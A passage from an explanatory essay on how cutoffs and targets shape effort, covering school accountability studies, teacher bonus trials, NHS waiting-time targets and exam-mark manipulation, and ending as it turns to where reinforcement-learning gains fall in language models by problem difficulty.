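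These results do not agree well, and "pressure" means something different in each study. A school that failed its federal target might have missed it by one pupil in one subgroup or by half the school. Lauen and Gaddis treat both kinds of school as equally under pressure, so their estimates may understate any triage in the schools that narrowly missed.

Researchers also define borderline pupils differently. Neal and Schanzenbach used tenths of the earlier distribution, and Lauen and Gaddis used a band within half a standard deviation of grade level. A study that puts everyone below the standard in one group can easily miss triage. Suppose half of that group are within reach and gain 4 points, while the other half are far below and gain nothing. The group gains 2 points on average, and the law appears to have helped weak pupils.

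Regression to the mean can also make the law appear to have helped weak pupils, if a study does not allow for the tendency of low scores to rise on the next test. The same problem affects comparisons of schools. A school that narrowly missed its target because several pupils had a bad day will tend to recover the following year even if nobody changes anything, and a study that treats the missed target as the start of pressure may attribute the recovery to the threat of sanctions.

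The Chicago design largely removes the pupils' rebound, and Ballou and Springer's comparison of years that counted with years that did not has a similar advantage. But their comparison has its own weakness, because schools could move effort from grades that did not count to grades that did, as one Chicago school on probation had done with its exam preparation books. Some of the overall gain in the grades that counted could therefore have come from effort taken away from pupils in other grades.

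These studies give fairly good support to the claim that schools respond to where the cutoff is, but much weaker support to the claim that they harm the weakest pupils. The harm depends on a high standard and shows up mainly on the high-stakes exam, and even there it often means a smaller gain rather than a loss.

### Ratings based on growth

By spring 2007, North Carolina was one of five states with federal permission to judge schools partly by how much scores rose between two tests. It had been rating schools on both growth and pass rates for a decade, so Ladd and Lauen could compare the two kinds of pressure within one state. Pupils below the standard gained under both, but only the pass-rate rating lowered the reading scores of stronger pupils.

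That is encouraging for growth ratings and agrees with the simulations by Macartney and colleagues, in which personal targets reduced inequality. But it also means the measurable benefit went to the pupils who were already ahead.

How much growth a test shows also depends on its scale. Neal and Schanzenbach cite work by Reardon, who followed one group of American children from first to fifth grade and found that the change in the gap between black and white pupils' scores depended heavily on the choice among reasonable scales. If researchers cannot say with confidence which of two large national groups grew more, a state will struggle to say which of two schools did.

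Adding growth to a rating doesn't necessarily remove the penalty for working with weak pupils either. Neal and Schanzenbach describe a study by Clotfelter and colleagues, which found that schools with many low achievers had more trouble keeping their teachers after North Carolina introduced its combined system in 1996. The evidence was mixed on whether the better teachers left, but incompetent teachers did not seem to account for most of the extra departures.

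Congress replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act. States must still test pupils every year and count how many are proficient, but the 100% goal is gone. They can now include pupils' growth in their ratings, and most do. They must also identify at least the lowest-performing 5% of schools that receive federal money for poor pupils. This replaces the fixed quota with a ranking, so whether a school is identified depends partly on how other schools do.

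States still set cutoffs for individual pupils, and these still differ from state to state. Bellwether's *Proficiency Confusion* puts the states' proficiency standards in reading and maths on a common scale so that people can compare how demanding they are. The same pupil may be borderline in one state and well above the cutoff in another.

England moved further from a single cutoff. Since 2016 its main measure for secondary schools has been Progress 8, which compares pupils' results in eight subjects with the national average for pupils who had similar scores at the end of primary school. A rise from grade 7 to grade 8 now counts as much as a rise from grade 3 to grade 4, so this measure largely removes the old reason to concentrate on turning Ds into Cs. The government also publishes the share of pupils who reach grade 5 or above in English and maths, which still depends on a cutoff. It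 could not calculate Progress 8 for the 2025 and 2026 exams because those pupils' primary-school tests were cancelled due to the pandemic.

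## Randomised trials of teacher bonuses

Comparing pupils before and after a pass mark starts to matter leaves some doubt about cause, because schools under pressure may differ from other schools in ways the scores don't show. A randomised trial removes most of that doubt by assigning rewards to schools at random. Large trials in Tanzania, Uganda and China tested a teacher bonus economists designed to remove the incentive to focus on borderline pupils.

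### Pay for percentile

In *Pay for Percentile*, Barlevy and Neal (2011) proposed paying teachers according to how each pupil ranks among pupils who began the year at the same level.

1. Test every pupil at the start of the year, and group each one with pupils in other teachers' classes who got the same score.
2. Test everyone again at the end of the year, and rank each pupil within the group.
3. Add up the percentile ranks of a teacher's pupils, and pay a bonus in proportion to the total.

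A pupil's percentile rank is the share of the group that the pupil beats. In the earlier example with a pass mark of 50, one extra point of instruction barely changed the chance that a pupil at 20 would pass. Under pay for percentile, that pupil competes only with others who started at 20. If they all otherwise get the same teaching, luck decides who ranks higher, and one extra point of instruction for one pupil raises that pupil's expected rank by 2.8 percentage points. The gain is the same for pupils who start at 50 or 80.

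Unlike a linear reward, the scheme does not depend on the test's scale, because stretching the scale leaves ranks unchanged. An education authority can therefore set a completely new test each year without repeating questions to keep scores comparable. Teachers then have less to gain from coaching pupils on last year's format.

Barlevy and Neal prove that the scheme can lead teachers to the socially optimal amount of effort, beyond which more effort would cost them more than the extra learning is worth. The proof depends on several conditions:

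- The contests must be fair. Pupils must start level and, if classmates or equipment affect learning, sit in comparable classes. Teachers must also be equally able, or at least not know privately how they compare with their rivals. If they do know, all of them make less than the optimal effort.
- The prize must be the right size, which is the value of one more point of learning divided by the rise in expected rank that it buys. If a point is worth 10 dollars in the example, beating the whole group should earn about 350 dollars. If luck matters more at some starting levels than at others, the prize has to vary too.
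- Luck must matter enough. If results involved almost no luck, one extra point would beat nearly everybody, so the formula would give a tiny prize. Teachers might then do better to make little effort and lose.

The optimal amount of effort can differ between pupils. If an hour of teaching adds more to a strong pupil's knowledge than to a weak one's, it is optimal to teach the strong pupil for more hours, and the scheme leads to this result. The scheme does not prevent cheating or reward qualities that tests cannot rank, such as curiosity.

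### Tanzania: several cutoffs against pay for percentile

In *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper compared pay for percentile with bonuses for reaching cutoffs. They randomly assigned 180 public primary schools to one of the two schemes or to no bonus, with 60 schools in each group. The trial covered grades 1 to 3 in the 2015 and 2016 school years. Both schemes had a budget of about 3 dollars per pupil, and the average bonus was roughly half a month's pay. Teachers in all three groups received reports on each pupil's starting level, so they had the information they would need to focus on pupils near a cutoff.

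In the cutoff schools, a teacher earned money for each skill a pupil mastered. Each skill had a fixed budget, which the organisers divided among the passes. With a budget of $1,000 for addition, for example, each pass would earn $4 if 250 pupils passed and $20 if only 50 did. Harder skills therefore tended to pay more per pass. In the first year, a first grader who could count earned the teacher $0.24, and a third grader who could multiply earned $1.74.

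In the other bonus schools, a pupil in the top 1% of a group earned the teacher $1.77 in each subject, and a pupil in the middle earned $0.89. The groups were not perfectly matched. First graders had no earlier scores, so the organisers grouped them by their school's past results.

Pupils sat two tests with very similar content. The incentivised test determined the bonuses. A sample of pupils took the non-incentivised test, which had no consequences for anyone. The table shows how much better pupils in schools with a bonus did than pupils in schools without one, in standard deviations of a combined maths and Kiswahili score.

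| Test | Year | Bonuses for several cutoffs | Pay for percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentivised | First | 0.17 | 0.059 (not significant) |
| Incentivised | Second | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Non-incentivised | First | 0.057 (not significant) | −0.027 (not significant) |
| Non-incentivised | Second | 0.095 | 0.041 (not significant) |

A gain of 0.22 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th, and a gain of 0.095 to about the 54th. Mbiti and colleagues think pupils simply tried harder on the test that mattered to their teachers. The cutoff bonuses also changed who sat that test, raising attendance by 5 percentage points in the second year. If the extra pupils were all unusually strong, the true gain in maths could be close to zero.

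Pay for percentile did not raise total learning more than the cutoffs did, although theory predicted that it would. Scores on the incentivised test were slightly higher under the cutoffs, but the difference of 0.096 could be due to chance. Cutoffs may have worked well because they gave teachers clear targets tied to the curriculum, whereas a teacher paid by percentile has to guess how pupils in distant schools will do. Teachers paid by percentile expected bonuses 18% lower than teachers paid by cutoffs did, though both groups expected far more than the average payment.

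### Why the even gains do not refute the model

Mbiti and colleagues divided pupils into fifths by starting level and, in the second year, found similar gains in every fifth under both schemes. If teachers had concentrated on pupils in the middle, those pupils should have gained most. The result is encouraging for anyone designing a bonus, but it is a weak test of the economic model because the cutoff scheme lacked the feature that produces triage in that model.

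Teachers could earn money for a third grader's results in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A weak pupil might be borderline in addition and a strong one in division, so most pupils were probably borderline in something. As the earlier example with cutoffs at 40 and 60 suggested, cutoffs close together spread effort over a wider range of pupils. The higher payments for harder skills also gave teachers a reason to help strong pupils, who would get no extra help under a single easy cutoff.

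Teaching may also work better on stronger pupils. If so, pay for percentile favours them too, and the researchers' model predicts a smaller difference between the two schemes. The first-year results fit this explanation fairly well, because the strongest fifth gained more than the weakest on the non-incentivised test, most clearly under pay for percentile. The second-year results fit it less well, because they show no detectable differences between fifths, though they are too imprecise to establish that the gains were equal.

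Mbiti and colleagues also found that scores did not pile up at the cutoffs, and most pupils scored well above or well below them. The researchers conclude that teachers did not target pupils near a cutoff. But the lack of a pile-up adds little to the evidence from the fifths, because successful tutoring could move a borderline pupil well past the cutoff. A child who comes to understand subtraction, for example, will tend to get most subtraction questions right.

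A fourth group of schools, with the same budget but a bonus that depended on only one skill, would have tested the model much more directly. If the bonus paid only for subtraction, pupils who could almost subtract should gain the most, and those who could not yet count or could already divide should gain little. Moving the cutoff to multiplication in half of these schools should shift the gains toward stronger pupils. If gains were spread evenly across pupils in the schools with several cutoffs but not in these, the extra cutoffs would be the likely reason. Many of the 180 schools had taken part in an earlier experiment with a single-threshold bonus, in 2013 and 2014, but results from different years and pupils are a poor substitute for a group in the same trial.

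### Uganda: pupils who leave before the exam

In Uganda, triage can mean that a pupil leaves school. *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools* (Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2018) reports that officials judge primary schools by a leaving exam at the end of grade 7 and have no reliable figures on how many pupils drop out before it. One district demoted 11 head teachers because many of their pupils had failed. To keep weak pupils from sitting the exam and failing, some schools hold them back or encourage them to find work. The head of a school with 104 pupils in grade 6 and 51 in grade 7 said her only option was to "narrow the bridge" between the two grades. Teachers in Texas kept weak pupils out of the count by referring them for special education, but those pupils stayed in school.

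The researchers offered pay for percentile to grade 6 maths teachers for one year, 2016. They selected 302 rural schools, sorted them by size and by whether they reported having maths textbooks, ranked them by past exam results and assigned alternate schools to the bonus. Each pupil could earn the teacher up to 20,000 shillings, about 6 dollars. Only pupils present during an unannounced visit at the end of the year counted, so teachers had a reason to keep weak pupils in class.

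Many sixth graders were years behind, and the weakest quarter answered fewer than half of the grade 1 and 2 questions correctly. On an ordinary grade 6 test, these pupils would have scored near zero whatever their teacher did, so teachers would have had little to gain by helping them, even though the contests were fair. The researchers therefore included questions from every grade from 1 to 6 and told the teachers they had done so.

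At the end of the bonus year, attendance was only slightly higher in the bonus schools, and the difference could have been due to chance. A year later, after the bonus had ended, 60% of the original pupils were still attending the same school, compared with 56% in schools that had not received the bonus. The effect came mainly from schools with textbooks, where attendance rose from 57% to 64%. There was almost no change in schools without textbooks.

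The published version of the study, Gilligan and colleagues (2022), reports no overall improvement in maths. According to the working paper, in schools with books, pupils who started in the top half gained 0.19 standard deviations on questions from grades 4 to 6, while pupils in the bottom half made no measurable gain. Yet attendance tended to rise more among the weaker pupils. The bonus may have made their schools more eager to keep them without giving them teaching or books they could learn from. The bonus also did not significantly raise the share of pupils who passed the leaving exam.

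Gilligan and colleagues suspect that teachers' effort and textbooks work best together. Teachers with the bonus reported spending more time marking, whether or not their schools had books. But the researchers did not assign books at random, so schools with books may have differed in other ways. The difference in the attendance effect between schools with and without books was also only marginally significant.

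The trial tested whether a modest reward for every pupil's progress could offset some of the pressure to push weak pupils out, and in schools with books the reward apparently did. The leaving exam stayed in place everywhere, so the trial did not measure how many pupils leave because of it.

### China: three ways of scoring a teacher

In *Pay by Design*, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 216 rural primary schools to a control group or to one of three bonus schemes for sixth-grade maths teachers. The first scheme scored teachers on their class's average result at the end of the year, the second on the class's average gain since the previous year, and the third on pay for percentile. In all three, teachers competed with those in other schools, and the bonus rose steadily with rank. The top prize was about one month's salary in some schools and two months' in others.

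After one year, pay for percentile had raised scores by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, depending on the statistical adjustments, and neither of the other schemes had a significant average effect. Pay for percentile clearly beat the average-gain scheme. Its lead over the average-result scheme was 0.064 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Doubling the prizes made no significant difference.

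Under pay for percentile, pupils gained across the range of starting levels within a class. Under the other two schemes, the researchers found no significant gains at any starting level. Since an average also rewards every pupil's points equally, this might suggest that teachers ignored the details of the scoring and divided their effort similarly under all three schemes.

Another comparison suggests otherwise. Before the trial, teachers had estimated how much each of 12 pupils would improve with and without an extra hour of personal help a week. Under the two schemes based on averages, the effect was 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations larger for the pupils whom teachers expected to respond most than for those they expected to respond least. The difference was not significant under pay for percentile. Even under the schemes based on averages, the pupils expected to respond most did not clearly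 outperform their counterparts in the control group.

The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the contrast between the schemes was not itself statistically significant. But the pattern is consistent with teachers directing effort to wherever it adds most to their own score, as in triage but without a cutoff. Teachers also disagreed about which pupils respond best, with 43% expecting the least from pupils in the top third of the class and 31% from those in the bottom third. If they acted on those beliefs, their choices would largely cancel out when results are averaged by starting level. The even gains across fifths in Tanzania could hide such choices too.

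### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the average gains came from differences in student intake or from low scores recovering on their own, which are both problems in the observational studies of schools. It is less useful for identifying who received the extra effort, because the researchers assigned bonuses to schools but teachers then decided whom to help, and the evidence on those decisions comes mostly from test scores. In Tanzania, even observers outside the classroom windows found no clear increase in the time teachers spent teaching.

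The trials were also short. The bonuses lasted one year in Uganda and China and two in Tanzania, where the strongest pupils' first-year advantage had faded by the second. Triage could instead grow over time, as teachers learn which pupils are worth the extra effort and share their methods with colleagues. A lasting scheme might also change who becomes a teacher.

The stakes were low compared with those in American schools. A Tanzanian teacher who ignored the scheme missed a bonus worth perhaps half a month's pay, while a Chicago school on probation could lose its principal and its teachers. The effect of doubling the prize in China is weak evidence of how teachers would respond to such a threat, especially if people respond differently to threats and bonuses, as Rahman suggested.

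None of the three trials randomly assigned schools to a single cutoff with serious consequences, the arrangement most likely to produce triage. To run such a trial, an education authority would have to choose by lottery which schools to threaten with sanctions. That would be hard to defend to parents and teachers, which may be why the most direct evidence on high-stakes cutoffs still comes from comparing pupils before and after a law changed.

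## Records that pile up at the cutoff: hospital waits and exam marks

English emergency departments record nearly every patient's arrival and departure times to the minute. If staff hurry patients out to beat the four-hour cutoff, the records will show more departures than expected at 3 hours 55 minutes and fewer at 4 hours 5 minutes. Economists use the term *bunching* for an excess of recorded results just on the passing side of a cutoff. They first measured it in tax records, where people arrange their incomes around the points where tax rates change.

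### Measuring the excess

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) covers 24.7 million visits to 184 major emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The quota for patients leaving within four hours was then 95%, down from 98% until 2010. In 2011-12, a hospital that missed the quota in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, more than twice what it earned from an average patient. Interviews with managers and doctors suggested that hospitals nevertheless cared more about the four-hour limit than about the quota, and tried every day to get as many patients as possible out in time.

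The Institute for Fiscal Studies commentary *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that more than 10% of patients left A&E in the last ten minutes before the four-hour deadline. The King's Fund cites a 2009 analysis that put the figure at 21%, when hospitals still had to meet the deadline for 98% of patients.

The rule applied to all hospitals at once, and nobody has systematic records of waits from before it, so Gruber and colleagues had to estimate how long patients would have waited without a deadline.

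1. Sort the visits into ten-minute bands by length, and count the visits in each band.
2. Mark off a window around the cutoff in which the rule could have changed how long patients stayed.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside the window, and extend it across the window.
4. Compare the curve with the actual counts. The excess before four hours is the number of patients whom staff moved forward, and it should equal the shortfall after four hours.

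As an equation, this is

$$c_j = \sum_{i=0}^{10}\beta_i\,w_j^{\,i} \;+\; \sum_{b=180}^{400}\gamma_b\,\mathbf{1}[w_j=b] \;+\; u_j$$

where *c* is the number of visits in the band that ends at *w* minutes. The first sum is the smooth curve, each γ is the gap between the curve and the actual count in one band of the window, and *u* is the remaining error. The window starts at 180 minutes, where the counts visibly change, and ends at 400, the point that makes the excess and the shortfall equal. Suppose the curve predicts 2,000 visits of three to four hours and 1,500 visits of four hours to 6 hours 40 minutes, while the records show 2,900 and 600. Staff then moved 900 patients forward.

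By this method, the deadline shortened the average visit by 7 minutes, and visits inside the window by 21 minutes. Patients who would have left after four hours, but left before then because of the deadline, went 59 minutes sooner on average. These figures compare actual waits with what would happen if the government dropped the deadline but hospitals kept the staff, software and routines they had built around it, so they exclude any effect of those changes.

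The curve is right only if the rule did not affect visits outside the window. Doctors might have taken time from patients who would otherwise have left after two hours. To check, the researchers measured how long new arrivals waited when many patients ahead of them were close to the deadline. New arrivals with an expected stay under three hours had no unusual delay. Those with an expected stay of three to four hours did wait longer, and the effect jumped when the patients ahead of them were about to reach four hours. So staff did triage in the sense used here, moving time from patients with hours left to those about to reach the deadline, but they did so mostly between similar patients.

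Staff could also produce a spike by recording a wait of 3:58 for a patient who left after 4:10. Made-up times usually overuse some final digits, but fewer than 1% of the records looked wrong on a test for this. In 2011-12, 23% of hospitals missed the quota by less than two percentage points, although altering a few records would have let them meet it. Neither check is conclusive. Someone can invent a time with an ordinary last digit. The researchers also measured waits only up to the decision to admit, after which a patient could still spend hours on a trolley.

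### What the rush changed

Admissions to a ward also spike just before four hours, but part of that spike would appear even if doctors treated everyone as before. Patients with long stays tend to be sicker and more often need a bed. If staff move some of them out of the emergency department before the cutoff, the admission rate just before four hours rises because the patients leaving then are sicker on average.

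Gruber and colleagues remove this effect by calculating the rate that the new mix would produce on its own:

$$\text{expected rate} = \rho A + (1-\rho)B$$

Here ρ is the share of patients who would have left between three and four hours anyway, *A* is their admission rate without the deadline, and *B* is the rate for the rest, whom staff moved forward. For example, if ρ is 60%, *A* is 30% and *B* is 50%, the expected admission rate is 38%. An observed rate above the expected one means doctors changed their decisions. The actual expected rate was 37.9%, and the observed rate was 42.5%.

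The table gives results from an earlier version of the paper, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), for patients who left between three and four hours after arriving.

| Outcome | Expected from the mix of patients | Change due to the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to a ward | 37.9% | +4.6 points |
| Sent home | 47.2% | −3.3 points |
| Referred elsewhere | 15.0% | −1.3 points |
| Tests in the department | 2.4 per patient | +0.1 |
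| Treatments in the department | 2.1 per patient | No clear change |
| Days in hospital afterwards | 2.3 | No clear change |
| Cost over 30 days | $2,607 | +$129 |
| Died within 30 days | 2.9% | −0.4 points |
| Died within a year | 9.0% | −0.3 points |

Doctors seem to have ordered extra tests instead of watching patients for longer. The extra admissions look like placeholders, since they brought no measurable increase in procedures or days in hospital. They still cost the government money, because it pays hospitals for each admission.

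Deaths within 30 days were 14% below the expected rate, a figure unchanged in the published version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023). The 2019 version estimated that the deadline kept 17,800 patients alive for at least 30 days in 2012-13. The IFS estimates about 15,000 fewer deaths, based on survival for a year.

### How good is the evidence that it saved lives?

The mortality estimate, unlike the estimate of waits, is valid only if the patients whom staff moved sooner to meet the deadline were typical of everyone who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. If doctors instead hurried stable patients to a ward and kept unstable ones in the department because moving them was dangerous, deaths would look low before four hours and high afterwards, even if the deadline saved nobody.

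Gruber and colleagues found little sign of this. The moved patients did not differ clearly in age or in how many had come by ambulance, and their medical histories were slightly worse, which would make the estimated benefit too small. Their risk of death, as predicted from these characteristics, was not clearly different either. Doctors also rarely had to choose between patients, because at a typical moment three or four patients were nearing the deadline and about as many doctors were on shift.

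But the prediction accounted for only 6% of the variation in who died. A low figure is normal for an outcome as rare as death, but much of the risk could still have depended on things a doctor could see at 3 hours 50 minutes that weren't in the database. The causes of death are some evidence that the moved patients weren't simply healthier. Circulatory, respiratory and digestive conditions accounted for about 70% of the reduction in deaths, but cancer deaths did not fall significantly, as they should have if the moved patients had been healthier overall. This pattern is weaker evidence against the worry about unstable patients, because they are more likely to have a stroke or sepsis than a slow-growing tumour.

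The effect is also large enough to warrant caution. If the average visit shortened by 7 minutes and each moved patient saved 59 minutes, staff moved about 12% of patients, or nearly 1.5 million visits a year. To save 17,800 lives among them, leaving an hour sooner would have to prevent more than one death per 100 moved patients, which is a lot for an hour's difference. A study cited in the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's explainer on long waits (RCEM, 2024) found that harm begins at around five hours, and many of the moved patients would have left before then. Patients who stayed in the same band may have benefited too, which would make the effect per patient smaller.

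Gruber and colleagues then asked whether shorter waits or extra admissions had saved the lives. The deadline changed both, so they looked for groups of patients for whom one changed more than the other.

- Across 36 diagnosis groups, the deadline cut waits most for the most serious conditions but did not raise admissions more for them. Deaths fell most in these groups.
- On days when the wards were crowded, the deadline caused fewer extra admissions but cut waits about as much as usual. The fall in deaths was about the same as on quieter days.

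Both comparisons point to shorter waits, but the first is weak. Serious conditions kill more patients, so an extra admission could also save more lives among those patients than among patients with sprained ankles. Comparing crowded and quiet days avoids most of that problem, but when beds are short, doctors may give up the least useful admissions first and keep the ones that save lives. In a VoxEU column, the researchers say that these relationships are not causal.

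The comparisons also don't establish how much of the 14% came from shorter waits. The 2019 text gives a reduction in mortality of 0.001 percentage points per minute saved and 2.2 points for 19 minutes, but 19 times 0.001 is 0.019. The main estimate is 0.4 points.

The better argument that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved lives is that those admissions brought so little extra care. About half of the time saved came from starting treatment earlier. Most of the rest came from a shorter stay in the department after treatment began, so admitted patients reached a specialist sooner. The deadline probably saved lives, but how many is much less certain.

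Patients near the four-hour deadline were often the ones in most need, unlike borderline pupils in many schools. Patients with minor injuries usually left well before four hours, and those near the deadline were more likely to have something serious that nobody had yet identified. IFS argues that the rule worked because it sped up care for these patients.

### After the deadline has passed

That advantage depends on most seriously ill patients still having a chance of leaving within four hours. According to the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, the median admitted patient in March 2024 spent 5 hours 7 minutes in the department, and the median patient who was not admitted spent 2 hours 37 minutes. The typical admitted patient had therefore already missed the four-hour deadline, and more of the patients approaching it were people who would go home.

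Lower quotas add to the problem. The King's Fund reports that 29% of people who came to a major department in 2024-25 were admitted to hospital. A department that got everyone else out within four hours would reach 71%. To meet a quota of 78%, it would need to get only about a quarter of its admitted patients out on time. The rest could wait all night without affecting the figure.

It is hard to establish whether staff take advantage of this. Gruber and colleagues' method assumes that the rule does not affect waits beyond 6 hours 40 minutes, so it could not detect neglect among the longest waits. Their test of new arrivals gives a hint, because the delay for new arrivals jumped when patients ahead of them were about to reach four hours. If patients past the deadline had kept the same priority, there would be no reason for a jump at that point. But the jump does not necessarily mean that those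 patients get less attention than they would without the rule.

The number of patients who waited more than 12 hours for a bed after a doctor had decided to admit them rose from just under 1,000 in the first quarter of 2015 to more than 155,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Most of that rise shouldn't be attributed to neglect, since emergency department staff can't create beds on a ward. But they and the bed managers can influence whether the next free bed goes to a patient who has waited 3 hours 50 minutes or one who has waited nine hours. Records of those choices would be a much better test of whether the cutoff steers effort toward borderline patients than the total number of long waits.

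Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, found no evidence of any of the harmful effects that critics had predicted for the four-hour rule. They used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England with an emergency department, where waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006. In the working paper, Kelman and Friedman (2007) distinguish two ways a target can backfire. Staff may neglect work that nobody measures, or they may make the measured result look better than it is.

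This result matters because many people had assumed there was harm. But it is specific to a period when hospitals were moving toward a 98% quota, which left very few patients past the deadline to neglect, and when money and staffing were also improving. It also does not fit perfectly with Gruber and colleagues' placeholder admissions. A comparison of whole hospitals could easily miss changes in decisions about patients within minutes of the deadline.

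Research on NHS waiting-time targets more generally is less reassuring. The Office of Health Economics summary *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes work by Graham Cookson which found that the targets shortened waits but worsened other measures, such as the share of patients who had to return to hospital. This harms patients treated within the target time as well as those who waited longer.

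### The plan to use average waits instead

In 2019 an NHS England review proposed replacing the four-hour rule with a set of measures that included the average wait. An average works like a linear reward because every minute counts equally, so no patient is borderline or hopeless. But a department can still focus on the waits that are easiest to shorten. If one patient stays 12 hours instead of four, staff can offset the extra 480 minutes by getting 48 people with minor injuries out ten minutes sooner. And if hospitals must keep the average below some limit, that limit becomes a new threshold for the whole department.

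The proposal also included a target for starting treatment quickly in patients with severe conditions. IFS thought this might save at least as many lives as the existing rule, since conditions such as sepsis and stroke accounted for much of the benefit. But staff often don't know a patient's condition on arrival. A target for named conditions could miss the patients who are hardest to diagnose, and it would give hospitals a reason to adjust the diagnoses they record. IFS also pointed out that there was little evidence on the right average.

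Matt Hancock, then Health Secretary, suggested in early 2020 that the four-hour rule would probably be scrapped. In *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, Black (2022) reported that NHS England still planned to abolish it two years later, and objected that waits much longer than four hours cause a notable rise in deaths among admitted patients. That is a strong argument for limiting long waits, but a weaker one for setting the limit at four hours.

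The government kept the cutoff rather than replacing it with the average and, as RCEM notes, announced the first of the lower interim quotas in December 2022. In 2026 the four-hour rule still applies alongside the newer limit on 12-hour waits, and trusts are working toward the interim quota of 82%. The 12-hour limit gives staff a reason to hurry for a patient who has waited 11 hours, which the four-hour rule does not, but no reason to hurry for one who has waited 13.

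Ambulance services have gone further toward a mixed approach. The King's Fund describes reforms that gave them separate measures for average response time and for longer waits. With both measures, a service can't use many quick responses to hide a few very long delays, and it still has a reason to speed up ordinary responses.

### Hospitals that land on their quota

Bunching can also appear among institutions. Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, looked for it in planned care. The standard requires that, at the end of each month, at least 92% of the patients on a trust's waiting list have waited less than 18 weeks. If trusts don't aim for 92%, they should score just above it about as often as just below.

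Quinn and colleagues used monthly scores for each general hospital trust from January 2016 to September 2021. They estimated how common scores were on each side of the 92% quota and tested whether the two estimates met there. A *t*-statistic above about 2 usually indicates a gap that chance does not easily explain.

| Financial year | Median score | *t*-statistic for a jump at 92% |
|---|---|---|
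| 2015-16 (three months) | 92% | 6.3 |
| 2016-17 | 92% | 9.2 |
| 2017-18 | 91% | 9.5 |
| 2018-19 | 89% | 8.7 |
| 2019-20 | 85% | 6.8 |
| 2020-21 | 64% | 1.9 |
| 2021-22 (six months) | 70% | 1.7 |

The jump disappeared during the pandemic, when almost no trust could reach 92%. This fits the idea that a quota matters most to institutions within reach of it. The NHS formally dropped the fines for missing the standard in 2017-18, but the jump was as clear that year as the year before. Quinn and colleagues suspect that trusts still wanted to avoid looking worse than their peers.

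They also argue that trusts may have chosen patients by the target instead of by clinical need, and that the standard gives no incentive to treat anyone who has already waited 18 weeks. The second point is not quite right for a trust below the 92% quota. If 90 of the 1,000 patients on a trust's list have waited too long, its score is 91%. Treating 11 of the 90 leaves 79 long waits among 989 patients and raises the score to just over 92%, while treating 11 recent arrivals instead would lower it. Unlike the four-hour rule, this standard can therefore reward a trust for treating people after the cutoff has passed. The incentive ends once the trust reaches 92%, and even before that it favours patients who have waited too long over those who are more seriously ill.

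The data contain only each trust's monthly score, so they can't show which patients got priority. A trust could also reach 92% by running extra clinics for everyone, or by finding people on the list who no longer needed treatment. Scores just above the quota show that trusts paid attention to it, but they reveal little about how trusts met it.

Cancer care has had several standards at once, and the same test gives mixed results for them between April 2010 and January 2023.

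| Cancer standard | Quota | Average score, 2010-11 to 2022-23 | Years with a clear jump at the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a specialist within two weeks of urgent referral | 93% | 96% to 85% | 2013-14, 2016-17 and 2018-19 |
| Start treatment within 31 days of deciding on it | 96% | 99% to 95% | 2012-13, 2015-16 and 2022-23 |
| Start treatment within 62 days of referral | 85% | 88% to 64% | Every year |

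For years most trusts met the 31-day standard so comfortably that they had little reason to think about the quota. The 62-day standard was harder to meet. It also covers several steps, from the first appointment to the scan to the operation, which gives a trust more chances to speed up a patient's care when it is running late. Fewer patients fall under it than under the two-week standard, so moving one or two inside the limit can change a trust's score. But small numbers also make percentages uneven, which can distort the results of this kind of test.

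### Marks that graders lifted over the line

Emergency staff can watch the clock and act at 3 hours 50 minutes, so real effort can produce a sharp spike in waits that end just before the cutoff. Teachers can't control exam scores that precisely. If tutoring lifts a pupil's expected score to just above the pass mark, luck on the day may still move the score ten points up or down. A sharp spike just above the pass mark therefore suggests that someone acted after seeing the score.

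New York's Regents exams, which pupils must pass to finish high school, had such a spike. In English, pupils were five times as likely to score 65, the minimum pass, as 64, and in history 14 times as likely, according to Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford University. Teachers marked papers from their own school, and state rules required them to re-mark the written answers on maths and science papers that scored 60 to 64.

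In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues applied the bunching method to 1.6 million exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks of 55 and 65, then compared it with the actual scores near those marks. They based the window around each pass mark on the marking rules, which indicated which scores a teacher could easily raise. On one English exam, a single extra point for an essay turned a 63 into a 67. The shortfall below each pass mark was about as large as the excess at or just above it. Teachers had raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or roughly 6% of all the exams.

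Changes in the marking rules provided a much stronger test than the shape of the curve. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that had just missed a pass, and the spike at the pass mark shrank by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the marking, and the spike disappeared. A change in pupils' knowledge could not have removed only the spike, so it must have come from the marking.

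The pass-fail reward that mattered most seems to have been the pupil's, rather than the school's or the teacher's. Dee and colleagues found that school ratings and teacher bonuses could not explain the pattern, and concluded that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing.

When a teacher raised a failing score to a pass, the pupil's chance of graduating from high school rose by about 17 percentage points. But the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma fell by about 10 points, probably because pupils raised from 64 to 65 in algebra went on to harder courses without having learned it properly, instead of having to study it again as those who failed did.

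## Where trained language models improve, by problem difficulty

GRPO's formula gives borderline problems the largest updates, but the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update from one can also raise or lower the pass rate on others. Researchers find out where the gains fall by comparing a model's results on individual problems before and after training. If RLVR works like triage, most of the gain should come on problems the starting model sometimes solved, and little on those it never solved.

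### One attempt and many attempts

Pass@1 is the chance that a single rollout is correct, averaged over a set of problems, and it is the score that developers usually report. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* rollouts is correct. For one problem with pass rate *p*,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

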